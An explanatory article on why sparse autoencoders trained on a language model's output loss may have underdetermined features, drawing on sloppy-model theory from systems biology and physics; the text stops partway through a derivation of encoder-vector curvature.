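# Sloppiness and underdetermination in interpretability tools trained on output loss

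## Interpretability tools and the loss they are trained on

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network reaches its output by studying the numbers inside it. A person cannot read those numbers directly, so researchers often train a second, simpler model to re-express them. Training adjusts this tool's parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the tool does its job. For some tools, the loss depends only on the language model's output. It is low if the model's predictions stay the same, or become predictable, when the tool replaces part of the model. Such a loss can tightly constrain the predictions while leaving the tool's parts almost unconstrained. Two training runs may then produce tools that work equally well but contain different parts, which is a problem because researchers interpret those parts.

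### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers for that token, called the *activation*. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, this vector has 768 entries. After the last layer, the model computes one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three logits gives the same probabilities, so the probabilities do not uniquely determine the logits.

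Each of the 768 entries usually has no clear meaning on its own. Most current work assumes instead that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the entries. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising this idea in 2022. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a cat, whose activation lies far along directions for furriness and pointed ears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that no operation in the residual stream, the main pathway between layers, singles out the original axes, so a concept may lie along any direction there. There can also be more such directions than entries. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

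The standard tool for finding such directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or *feature*, has two vectors of its own, an encoder direction eᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The SAE first computes how strongly each feature is on, then adds up the contributions:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + tᵢ)

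x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here tᵢ is a learned offset, c is a learned constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. A penalty on the sum of the zᵢ keeps most of them at zero for each token. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values.

The encoder direction thus determines on which inputs a feature switches on, and how strongly. The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activation once it is on. These are separate facts about a feature, and an interpreter can go wrong by reading one off the other. Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. An encoder that measures the first without interference from the second must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so it has to point along (1, −0.75). Its cosine similarity with its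 own decoder direction is then 0.8. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle.)

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured this cosine in published SAEs. It averaged about 0.8 in most layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B and was clearly lower in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared encoder directions with the vectors the model uses to represent input tokens, and decoder directions with the vectors it uses to score output tokens. In Llama's early layers, many encoder directions but almost no decoder directions lined up with a coherent group of tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the decoder directions did, and the encoder matches had disappeared well before then. To check the decoder matches, they set a feature's zᵢ to zero, which removes exactly zᵢdᵢ from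 the activation, and measured the change in the logit of the token that the decoder direction pointed to. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, the logit changed more than when they removed a comparison feature of similar size. This intervention cannot test a claim about the encoder, because it does not show when the feature would have activated.

### Reproducing the activation or preserving the output

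There are two obvious ways to measure how good an SAE's x̂ is. A *reconstruction loss* compares x̂ with x, usually by the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². An *output loss* instead compares the model's original final probabilities with those it produces when x̂ replaces x and the remaining layers run as usual.

The usual measure for that last comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities p and new probabilities q it is the sum, over all tokens, of p·ln(p/q). Take the three-token model again, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and suppose that inserting the tool changes the probabilities to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Then

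KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027.

If the tool had instead swapped the probabilities of the two leading tokens, giving (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the divergence would be about 0.63. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Exchanging p and q in the first case changes it from 0.027 to 0.029, so the order matters, but only slightly when the distributions are close.

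Training an SAE on reconstruction takes less compute than training it on output loss, because the model's later layers do not have to run. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) argues against reconstruction loss. Squared error gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, but the model may make little use of some of these directions. Because an SAE has a limited number of features, a reconstruction loss may lead it to use many of them on variation that does not affect the model's predictions.

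Braun and colleagues found an instance in GPT-2 small. Just before layer 10, the direction of greatest variation mostly separates the first token of a text from all the others. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the thirty directions of greatest variation. Yet their reconstruction-trained SAE had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from this direction, while an SAE trained with an output loss (and a reconstruction loss only at later layers) had 2 features in the same region. The waste is clear but limited, since 593 is around two per cent of the features the SAE used.

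A later result suggests that the mismatch is real but fairly easy to reduce. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction loss and switched to a mixture of reconstruction loss and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. The extra prediction error from inserting the SAE fell by 20 to 50 per cent, but tests of the features' usefulness gave mixed results. Karvonen kept the reconstruction term because training on KL divergence alone tends to make reconstruction worse, since several different activations can lead the later layers to the same prediction.

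### What the output leaves open

Suppose a prediction depends on two internal numbers, a and b, only through their sum, and observation shows that the sum is 5. Then a = 2 and b = 3 fit the data, but so do 5 and 0, or 100 and −95. A million more observations of the same output would determine the sum more precisely but would not narrow the possible values of a.

Suppose (a, b) is a decoder direction multiplied by its strength, and the later layers depend only on a + b. One training run might end with (5, 0) and another with (0, 5). These vectors are at right angles, but they produce identical outputs when inserted into the model. A reconstruction loss would remove the ambiguity in this case, because if the activation to be explained is (2, 3), only (2, 3) has zero error.

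Real cases are rarely so simple. If a second output depends on a + 1.001b, the two outputs together determine both numbers, since subtracting one from the other leaves 0.001b. Statisticians would call a and b *identifiable*. But if each output has an error of 0.01, the estimate of b has an error of about 14, which for most purposes is as bad as no estimate. Physicists who study such models call a combination like the sum a stiff direction and one like the difference a sloppy direction. An interpreter can't detect this sloppiness from the loss curve, because the loss is low and the predictions are right even when b could have come out quite different.

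### What a second run reveals

One easy way to find out what the training determines is to train the tool again. Training starts from random numbers, which the computer generates from a *seed*. If two runs differ only in their seed, the training did not determine whatever differs between the finished tools. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two runs can also agree because they share a sparsity penalty or a way of choosing starting values. The comparison also depends on what the seed controls. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, kept the training data in the same order and varied only the starting weights, whereas Braun and colleagues used seeds that also changed which texts the SAE was trained on.

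Some differences between runs are trivial, and a fair comparison has to remove them first. Two SAEs may hold the same features in a different order. A feature's decoder vector may also be twice as long in one SAE as in the other and its strength half as large, which leaves their product unchanged. Researchers remove differences in length by scaling decoder vectors to length 1. To remove differences in order, they pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, often using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By that standard, two runs on a layer of Pythia-160M,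 a small research model, shared 42 per cent of their features, although both were trained on the same data with reconstruction loss.

The customary threshold of 0.7 deserves some suspicion. It is well above chance, since in 768 dimensions the best match for a given direction among 16,000 random ones has a cosine of only about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.7 is also an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of a matched vector's squared length can be orthogonal to its partner. Gerasimov and colleagues take the value from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which used it for a different purpose, to separate the features of a large SAE that a smaller SAE already had from those it lacked. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after exploratory analysis, and 0.4 for SAEs on a Gemma model. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the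 threshold, the share of stable features fell, but the ranking of the types of SAE stayed the same. Comparisons between types at one threshold are therefore fairly safe, but a percentage of stable features is hard to interpret without the matching rule used to calculate it.

That goes for the choice of vector too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count, which needs only a decoder match above 0.7, and a strict one like that of Paulo and Belrose. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, do without a threshold and average the absolute cosine over all matched pairs:

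(1/n) · Σ |dᵢ · d′ᵢ| / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ᵢ‖)

TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached an average of about 0.80. That average can include many poor matches, even though it sounds far better than 42 per cent. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors also need not agree equally well across seeds. Templeton, Batson and Henighan's *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* describes an example, which it credits to a replication by Neel Nanda. Among features that almost never switch on, the encoder directions were nearly identical to one another and pointed the same way in every seed, while the decoder directions were indistinguishable from random vectors. Whether those features are classed as arbitrary or perfectly reproducible therefore depends on whether one compares decoders or encoders.

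### A working tool and meaningful parts

A tool works as a whole if inserting it into the model preserves the model's predictions. This is not evidence that the tool's parts are meaningful, for instance that feature 4,017 corresponds to a concept the model itself uses. A convincing label is not evidence of this either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, even though agreement between seeds collapsed. A good description of when a feature activates also does not guarantee that the feature has a matching effect on the output. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features in many different contexts and found that few had one consistent effect on the logits.

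Researchers disagree about how much uniqueness an interpretation needs. Paulo and Belrose accept an SAE's features as one of several useful ways to divide up the activation space. Song and colleagues object that other researchers cannot replicate or build on a finding about a feature if the next training run does not produce it. Both positions seem right for different claims. The claim that removing a vector lowers the probability of *Paris* stays true even if removing many other vectors would do the same. But the claim that this vector is the model's direction for *Paris* fails if a quite different vector fits that description equally well. The question is open for SAEs trained on either loss, steering vectors that researchers add to an activation to change behaviour, subspaces and circuits selected because they reproduce the output, methods that split a network's weights into parts, and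 assistant models that learn to predict behaviour from activations.

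## Sloppy models in biology and physics

Biologists encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did. In 2003 and 2004, Kevin Brown, James Sethna and colleagues published a model of how a line of rat cells responds to growth factors, which are proteins that make cells divide or mature. The signal travels through a network of enzymes that switch one another on and off, and the model uses differential equations to track each enzyme's activity over time. Its 48 parameters are mostly reaction rates and Michaelis constants (the concentrations at which enzymes run at half their top speed). These are hard to measure inside a living cell, so Brown and colleagues adjusted all 48 together until the model matched 68 data points from 14 experiments.

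The model fitted the data reasonably well, but its parameters remained almost unknown. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues report in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* that the 95 per cent confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) report in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that the uncertainty was a factor of a million for the least certain parameters. The model's predictions were still precise. For instance, it predicted how the activity of the enzyme ERK would change after a dose of growth factor if one branch of the network was blocked. Experiments confirmed some of its predictions about such interventions.

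### Cost, Hessian and Fisher information

To explain this, one has to measure how fast the predictions change as the parameters change. Write θ for the list of parameters, dᵢ for a data point, yᵢ(θ) for the model's prediction of it and σᵢ for the measurement error. The residual rᵢ = (yᵢ(θ) − dᵢ)/σᵢ is the misfit in units of that error, and the *cost* is

C(θ) = ½ Σ rᵢ²

The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, Hⱼₖ = ∂²C/∂θⱼ∂θₖ, evaluated at the best fit. Each eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, or a particular combination of parameters. Moving a distance s from the best fit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the cost by about ½λs². A stiff direction has a large λ, so even a small step makes the fit much worse. A sloppy direction has a small λ, so the data leave a large uncertainty along it, about 1/√λ.

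If the model fits the data exactly, all residuals are zero and the Hessian reduces to JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives ∂rᵢ/∂θⱼ. For normally distributed measurement errors, this is also the *Fisher information matrix*. The Fisher matrix has a more general definition, which applies to any model that assigns a probability p(x|θ) to each possible outcome x:

Fⱼₖ = E[ (∂ ln p/∂θⱼ) · (∂ ln p/∂θₖ) ]

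Here E is the average over outcomes drawn from the model. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. This approximation holds whichever distribution comes first.

In the earlier example of two outputs, a + b and a + 1.001b, JᵀJ has the eigenvalues 4.0 for the sum of a and b and 0.00000025 for their difference, before dividing by the measurement error. One over the square root of the smaller eigenvalue is 2,000, so an error of 0.01 in each output becomes an error of 20 along the sloppy direction. This direction involves a and b equally, so the error in b is 20/√2, or about 14, as given earlier.

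### Three decaying exponentials

Two parameters can show a stiff and a sloppy direction, but the characteristic pattern needs more. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, used radioactive decay. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of three radioactive substances and an instrument records only their total signal:

y(t) = exp(−γ₁t) + exp(−γ₂t) + exp(−γ₃t)

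The task is to recover the three decay rates. Waterfall and colleagues took the logarithms of the rates as parameters and spaced the measurements evenly in the logarithm of time. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian then has the entries

Hⱼₖ = γⱼγₖ / (γⱼ + γₖ)²

For decay rates of 1, 2 and 4, the matrix has rows (0.250, 0.222, 0.160), (0.222, 0.250, 0.222) and (0.160, 0.222, 0.250), and its eigenvalues are 0.654, 0.090 and 0.0057. Moving along the stiffest direction speeds up all three decays by similar proportions, so the whole curve falls sooner. Moving along the sloppiest direction speeds up the fastest and slowest decays and slows the middle one, and these effects largely cancel. The largest eigenvalue is about 115 times the smallest, so a move along the sloppiest direction must be about 11 times as long as one along the stiffest to change the curve by the same amount.

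Bringing the rates closer together makes this much worse. With rates of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, the eigenvalues are 0.712, 0.037 and 0.0008, and the ratio of largest to smallest is over 900. Waterfall and colleagues derived a general rule for models like this, in which all the parameters play the same role. If the parameters lie within a small range ε, the m-th eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, so each is smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. The derivation depends on a conjecture about matrices that they tested numerically but did not prove. For a mixture of twelve common radioactive substances, they found that successive eigenvalues differed by nearly a factor of ten and the whole set spanned a factor of 10¹⁰. The eigenvalues spread this widely because the curves, whether three or twelve, have similar shapes and can substitute for one another. The twelve-substance calculation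 used the correct model and complete data, so a shortage of measurements was not the cause.

If the amounts of the substances are unknown too, even the number of substances becomes hard to recover. The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos discussed the first of these two curves in 1956:

y₁ = 0.0951 exp(−t) + 0.8607 exp(−3t) + 1.5576 exp(−5t)

y₂ = 0.305 exp(−1.58t) + 2.202 exp(−4.45t)

| t | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
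|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2.513 | 1.668 | 0.768 | 0.378 | 0.088 | 0.015 |
| y₂ | 2.507 | 1.672 | 0.769 | 0.376 | 0.089 | 0.013 |

The curves never differ by more than 0.0065, about 0.25% of their starting value, although they share no decay rate. Very accurate data are enough to distinguish the curves, but still do not determine the parameters well. A test file for fitting software, Ceres Solver's *Lanczos3*, lists values of the first curve rounded to five digits, with the parameters that fit them best. The best estimate for the amount of the slowest-decaying substance is 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.017, while the true value is 0.0951.

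Fitting a straight line is not a sloppy problem. If y = a + bx and the measurements are at x = −1, 0 and 1, the Hessian has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The data determine the intercept and the slope about equally well, and neither can make up for an error in the other. This does not depend on the small number of parameters. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) shows the same for a plane fitted to a cloud of points, where all the eigenvalues are roughly the same size.

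### Seventeen models from systems biology

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues asked whether the growth-factor model was unusual. They collected 17 models of biological systems such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they used the published parameter values to simulate how every molecule's concentration changed over time. They then computed the Hessian for small proportional changes in the parameters.

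All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so parameters could typically vary over a thousand times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, leaving no gap at which a modeller could separate important parameter combinations from unimportant ones.

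Gutenkunst and colleagues also found that the stiff and sloppy directions rarely coincide with single parameters. For each parameter, they measured how far it can move before the model's behaviour changes by a set amount, both with the other parameters fixed (I) and with the others adjusting to compensate (P). I/P is 1 if an eigenvector points along the parameter's axis, and very few parameters came close to that. In the example with decay rates 1, 2 and 4, the middle rate has an I/P of 0.19, so compensation lets it move about five times as far. A modeller who varies one parameter at a time can therefore wrongly conclude that the data constrain it well.

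Even a large amount of data of the same type can leave many parameters poorly determined. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that if each model were fitted to a hundred times as many data points as it had parameters, with a 10 per cent error in each point, most models would still have many parameters with an uncertainty above 100 per cent. This idealised calculation used the curvature at one point in parameter space. Such approximations can mislead in sloppy directions, where the quadratic term is small and higher-order terms dominate. For the growth-factor model, however, Brown and Sethna had sampled many parameter sets that fit the data, and these showed the same pattern.

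Measuring the parameters one by one would be a poor alternative. The ERK prediction depends on 24 of the 48 parameters, and an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25 per cent to match the precision of the original fit. If one of them were known only to within a total range of a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be almost useless, even with the other 23 known to within 25 per cent. This is true of about 18 of the 24 parameters. In each of these cases, every parameter would be better known than after the original fit, yet the prediction would be much worse. The errors left by the fit compensate for one another, but errors in separate measurements would not be expected to.

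Sloppiness may also explain some of the robustness of living things. In a well-known model of how fruit-fly embryos form their segments, which also has 48 parameters, about one in 200 random parameter sets produces the right pattern. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, point out that the model is sloppy. If only about five combinations of parameters matter, each needs only a 35 per cent chance of taking an acceptable value to give that success rate. If all 48 parameters mattered equally, each would need a chance of about 90 per cent, which would suggest that evolution had made the network remarkably robust. If sloppiness is the explanation, much of the robustness follows from the mathematics of chemical networks and needs no special adaptation.

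### The model manifold

The analysis so far describes only small changes around one best fit. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2009) considers all the predictions a model can make. For example, a sum of two exponentials measured at three times gives three numbers for each choice of the two rates. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, and as the rates vary, the point moves over a surface called the *model manifold*. Fitting the model means finding the point on this surface closest to the data. The Fisher matrix converts small steps in the parameters into distances along the surface.

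The surface has edges where a decay rate goes to zero or infinity, since the predictions stay finite in those limits, and where the two rates become equal. With more parameters and measurements, the surface becomes a higher-dimensional manifold, which Transtrum, Machta and Sethna found to be long in a few dimensions and extremely thin in the others. This shape is usually called a hyper-ribbon. In an eight-parameter example, its widths ranged over about four powers of ten and closely followed the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues.

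The reason is that a smooth curve has little freedom left once a few of its points are fixed. For example, if a sum of any number of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients starts at 1 and falls to 0.368 at t = 1, its value at t = 0.25 can lie anywhere between 0.37 and 0.78. If the curve is then measured to be 0.487 at t = 0.5, the middle of the range possible there, the range at t = 0.25 narrows to between 0.56 and 0.65, less than a quarter of its former width. Each further measurement narrows the remaining range by a roughly constant factor, provided the measurements are close together compared with the time over which the curve changes its behaviour. The widths of the manifold therefore shrink geometrically, and the first few account for most of the freedom of a model with many parameters.

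This also explains why a collective fit can predict well. If the new quantity is another point on the same kind of curve, the old data have already fixed most of it, and the parameter combinations that remain free have little influence on it. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) states that this works only when the prediction depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. A good fit does not ensure a good prediction of a quantity that depends on a sloppy combination. For example, knowing the radioactive mixture's total precisely is little help in predicting how fast one substance decays once it is separated from the others.

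### Simplifying a model at the boundary

One might hope to simplify a sloppy model by deleting its sloppiest parameter. But the sloppiest direction usually mixes many parameters, so there is no single one to delete. The *manifold boundary approximation method* gets round this by using the edges of the manifold. It has four steps:

1. Compute the Fisher matrix and find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.
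2. Starting in that direction, follow the straightest possible path along the manifold (a geodesic) until it reaches an edge.
3. Work out which parameters have gone to zero or infinity there, and write down the simpler model that holds in this limit. It has one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the simpler model to the behaviour of the original one, and start again.

Because the manifold is thin in the sloppiest direction, the edge is near and the predictions change little along the path to it. The path starts along a complicated mixture of parameters but tends to turn toward a simple limit. In the growth-factor model, for example, one reaction has the rate k[A][B]/(K + [A]), where [A] and [B] are concentrations. At one edge, k and K both become infinite while their ratio stays finite. The rate is then (k/K)[A][B], which has one parameter, k/K, instead of two.

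By repeating these steps, Transtrum and a colleague reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The small model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is not sloppy. Its parameters can also be traced back to the original model. One of them, for example, is given by an explicit formula that multiplies and divides seven of the original parameters. But the method explores only one corner of the manifold, and other routes can lead to other simple models.

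*The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) shows that fitting algorithms often run into an edge of the model manifold and push parameters towards infinity before finding a good fit. Unless the data are very accurate, even a typical best fit has many of these "evaporated" parameters. An extreme parameter value in a fitted sloppy model of a cell may therefore reflect the fitting more than the cell's biology.

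### Units and the choice of parameters

The most basic objection to this analysis is that the eigenvalues depend on how the model is parameterized. As Transtrum and colleagues acknowledge, changing the unit of a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column in the Fisher matrix by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The straight line has the same problem. If the measurements are at x = 100, 101 and 102, the eigenvalues for the intercept and slope are about 30,600 and 0.0002. The data are as good as before, but the intercept is now far from them, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the intercept. Describing the line by its slope and its height at x = 101 makes the eigenvalues 3 and 2 again.

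Waterfall and colleagues used polynomials to show that sloppiness can depend on how a model is parameterized. If the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, a polynomial fitted between 0 and 1 is very sloppy, because the powers of x have similar shapes on that interval. Rewriting the same polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which have distinct shapes, makes every eigenvalue equal.

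There are three replies to the objection that sloppiness depends on the choice of parameters. The first is to use the logarithms of the parameters, as most of these studies do. A change of units only adds a constant to a parameter's logarithm, so it no longer affects the eigenvalues. When Gutenkunst and colleagues rescaled the growth-factor model so that every rate and concentration was one, its eigenvalues still spanned five powers of ten. The second reply is that the parameters are not arbitrary, because a mutation or a drug acts on a particular reaction, and no biologist can intervene on a Legendre-like mixture of forty rate constants. The third is that the widths of the manifold are distances between predictions, so they do not depend on how the model is parameterized.

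The last reply is the best evidence that sloppiness is more than an artifact of the chosen coordinates, but it concerns the predictions as a set, not how well any individual parameter is determined. The second reply matters more for individual parameters, and it also applies to interpretability. New coordinates might remove the sloppiness from an SAE, but they would be of little use to researchers who want to interpret the original directions.

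### Sloppy and unidentifiable

Sloppiness is different from unidentifiability, though people often treat the two as the same. Sloppiness concerns the spread of the eigenvalues relative to one another, while identifiability depends on how large they are compared with the noise. A model whose eigenvalues run evenly from 100 to 10¹⁰, in units of the measurement error, is very sloppy, but even its worst-determined parameter combination has an uncertainty of only 1/√100, or 0.1. Conversely, a model with nine well-determined combinations and one that has no effect is unidentifiable, but it lacks the even spread of a sloppy model. White and colleagues give examples of both kinds and suggest an eigenvalue of about 1 as the practical dividing line for identifiability.

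*Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) criticises modellers who cite sloppiness as an excuse for poor parameter estimates. The term also has no agreed threshold. That paper counts a model as sloppy if its eigenvalues span at least six powers of ten, whereas *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) requires only about three. The number of sloppy models is therefore a poor guide to how many parameters cannot be estimated.

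Repeating the same measurements multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same number, so it improves every estimate but leaves the ratios unchanged. Adding different experiments can help much more. In 2010 Apgar and colleagues searched about 164,000 possible experiments for the growth-factor model, with varying doses of growth factors and amounts of particular proteins. They selected five by repeatedly choosing the experiment that most increased the smallest eigenvalue. Each of the five left different parameter combinations undetermined, and simulations indicated that together they would determine all 48 parameters to within 10 per cent.

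This shows that the parameters of a sloppy model can be determined in principle. White and colleagues accept the calculation but question whether it would work on a real cell, because it assumes that the 48-parameter model is correct, and that model uses a standard approximation for enzyme reactions. They built a more detailed, 70-parameter version without the approximation and chose its parameter values so that the approximation should cause errors of at most 10 per cent in any one reaction. They then used the detailed model in place of a real cell, simulated the five experiments with it and fitted the simpler model to the results.

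The simpler model could not fit the data from the five new experiments. With 7,000 data points, an adequate model should leave a sum of squared residuals of about 7,000, but the sum was typically above 100,000 and never below 96,000. The parameter uncertainties were still fairly small, at around 40 per cent. However, once White and colleagues allowed for the model's error, the uncertainty of its predictions covered almost the whole possible range. The simpler model leaves out details that became important in the new experiments. The 70-parameter model includes those details, but its parameters were unidentifiable from the five experiments.

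Neither group carried out the five experiments, so the dispute rests on two sets of simulations. White and colleagues also chose the "real cell" themselves, and the simple model might have done better with a different one. But they found a similar loss of predictive power in a model of DNA repair, using real irradiation experiments. Their result seems to be more a reason to check the fit than to give up on experimental design. Precise estimates deserve some trust if the model still fits after experiments chosen to expose its sloppy directions, but not if it no longer fits.

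### Prediction and mechanism

Transtrum and colleagues suggest that science in general succeeds because sloppiness is so widespread, which lets simple theories leave out most of the underlying details. For example, physicists can describe how ink spreads in water without knowing how each molecule moves. In a simulation of randomly hopping particles, two quite different hopping rules soon produce indistinguishable clouds if their average drift and spread agree. The other microscopic details become sloppy as time passes.

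In *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023), the philosopher David Freeborn accepts only part of this argument. He agrees that a system's sloppiness explains why a simple model of it works, but says we then have to explain why so many systems are sloppy. Mathematical results show that smooth enough models must be sloppy, but Freeborn replies that this only raises the question of why real systems are so smooth.

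Freeborn's other criticism bears more directly on interpretation. Even if one believes only in the stiff combinations, because they would survive any correction to the sloppy ones, their meaning still depends on the rest of the model. In the 12-parameter version of the growth-factor model, one parameter looks like the rate of a single reaction between two proteins, but in the full model it summarises a chain of several reactions. Its value is well determined in both models, but its interpretation is not. Sloppiness also offers no protection if the true model is one nobody has thought of yet. For example, general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, and no adjustment of Newton's parameters would have produced it.

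Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating is not always understanding* that when a model's predictions hardly depend on most of its parameters, the predictions are reliable for that reason. But a correct prediction is then also poor evidence that those parameters, and the causal mechanism they describe, are right. Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) had advised modellers to care more about predictions than parameters unless they were directly interested in the reactions themselves. Researchers who interpret the directions of an SAE have that kind of interest in its parts.

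Gelens and colleagues propose comparing detailed models with simpler ones as a remedy for sloppiness. They model the cell division cycle in frog embryos with 13 free parameters, and again with 3 by replacing part of the network with a response curve that experimenters have measured directly. Both models reproduce nearly the same oscillation. Gelens and colleagues then asked which rates of making and destroying a key protein, cyclin B, are compatible with a 40-minute cycle. In the detailed model, a wide region of rates was compatible because changes elsewhere in the network could compensate. The region was much narrower in the model with the measured curve. The comparison shows that the cycle depends on the shape of this response, but identifying the molecular reactions that produce it would still require the detailed model and measurements of its parts.

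## Which encoder and decoder directions an output loss constrains

The sloppiness analysis that physicists apply to models of cells also works for an SAE trained on output loss. The SAE's parameters are its encoder and decoder vectors, and its predictions are the language model's next-token probabilities. A standard second-order expansion gives the curvature of the loss for each vector. This curvature shows which of the vector's components are tightly constrained by training and which are barely constrained.

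### From the activation to the output

Let p be the model's original probabilities and u a small change in its logits. The resulting KL divergence is about ½uᵀFu, where

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, with the logits as its parameters. (The matrix diag(p) has p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) The quantity uᵀFu is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. For the three-token model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the first logit by 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of 0.00105, and the exact value is 0.00104. Raising all three logits by 0.1 gives zero, because softmax ignores a common shift. A change in the logit of a very improbable token also has almost no effect.

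The expansion has no term proportional to u, only a curvature term. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) points out that the divergence from the original output is at its minimum when nothing changes, so its slope there is zero.

Now suppose that the tool shifts the activation by a small vector δ. The logits change by about Jδ, where J now stands for the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Putting u = Jδ into the first formula gives

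KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ

The matrix G, called the *output metric*, measures a change in the activation by its effect on the output instead of by its length. An activation direction has a small eigenvalue if the later layers barely respond to it, or if they respond only by changing the logits of improbable tokens. An activation also affects predictions at later positions in the text, so a full calculation adds up those effects and includes cross terms between positions.

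Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the approximation on 11 language models by slightly perturbing activations at three depths. The measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted divergence, with a median of 1.000. Picozzi also tested a more practical change, removing active SAE features from Pythia-410M one at a time. Across 303 removals, the predicted divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

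### The curvature of decoder and encoder vectors

If each decoder vector dᵢ changes by a small amount Δdᵢ, the reconstruction changes by δ = Σ zᵢΔdᵢ. Inserting this into the formula and averaging over inputs, which E[…] denotes here, gives

rise in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Δdᵢᵀ E[zᵢzⱼG] Δdⱼ

The curvature for decoder vectors i and j is therefore E[zᵢzⱼG], and for a single vector it is E[zᵢ²G]. Only inputs where feature i is active contribute to this average. The loss doesn't constrain a component of dᵢ if the later layers don't respond to it on any of those inputs, even if they respond strongly to the same direction on other inputs.

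For the encoder, a small change Δeᵢ alters the feature's strength by Δeᵢ · x whenever the feature is on. The reconstruction then changes by (Δeᵢ · x)dᵢ, and the curvature is

E[1(active) · (dᵢᵀGdᵢ) · xxᵀ]

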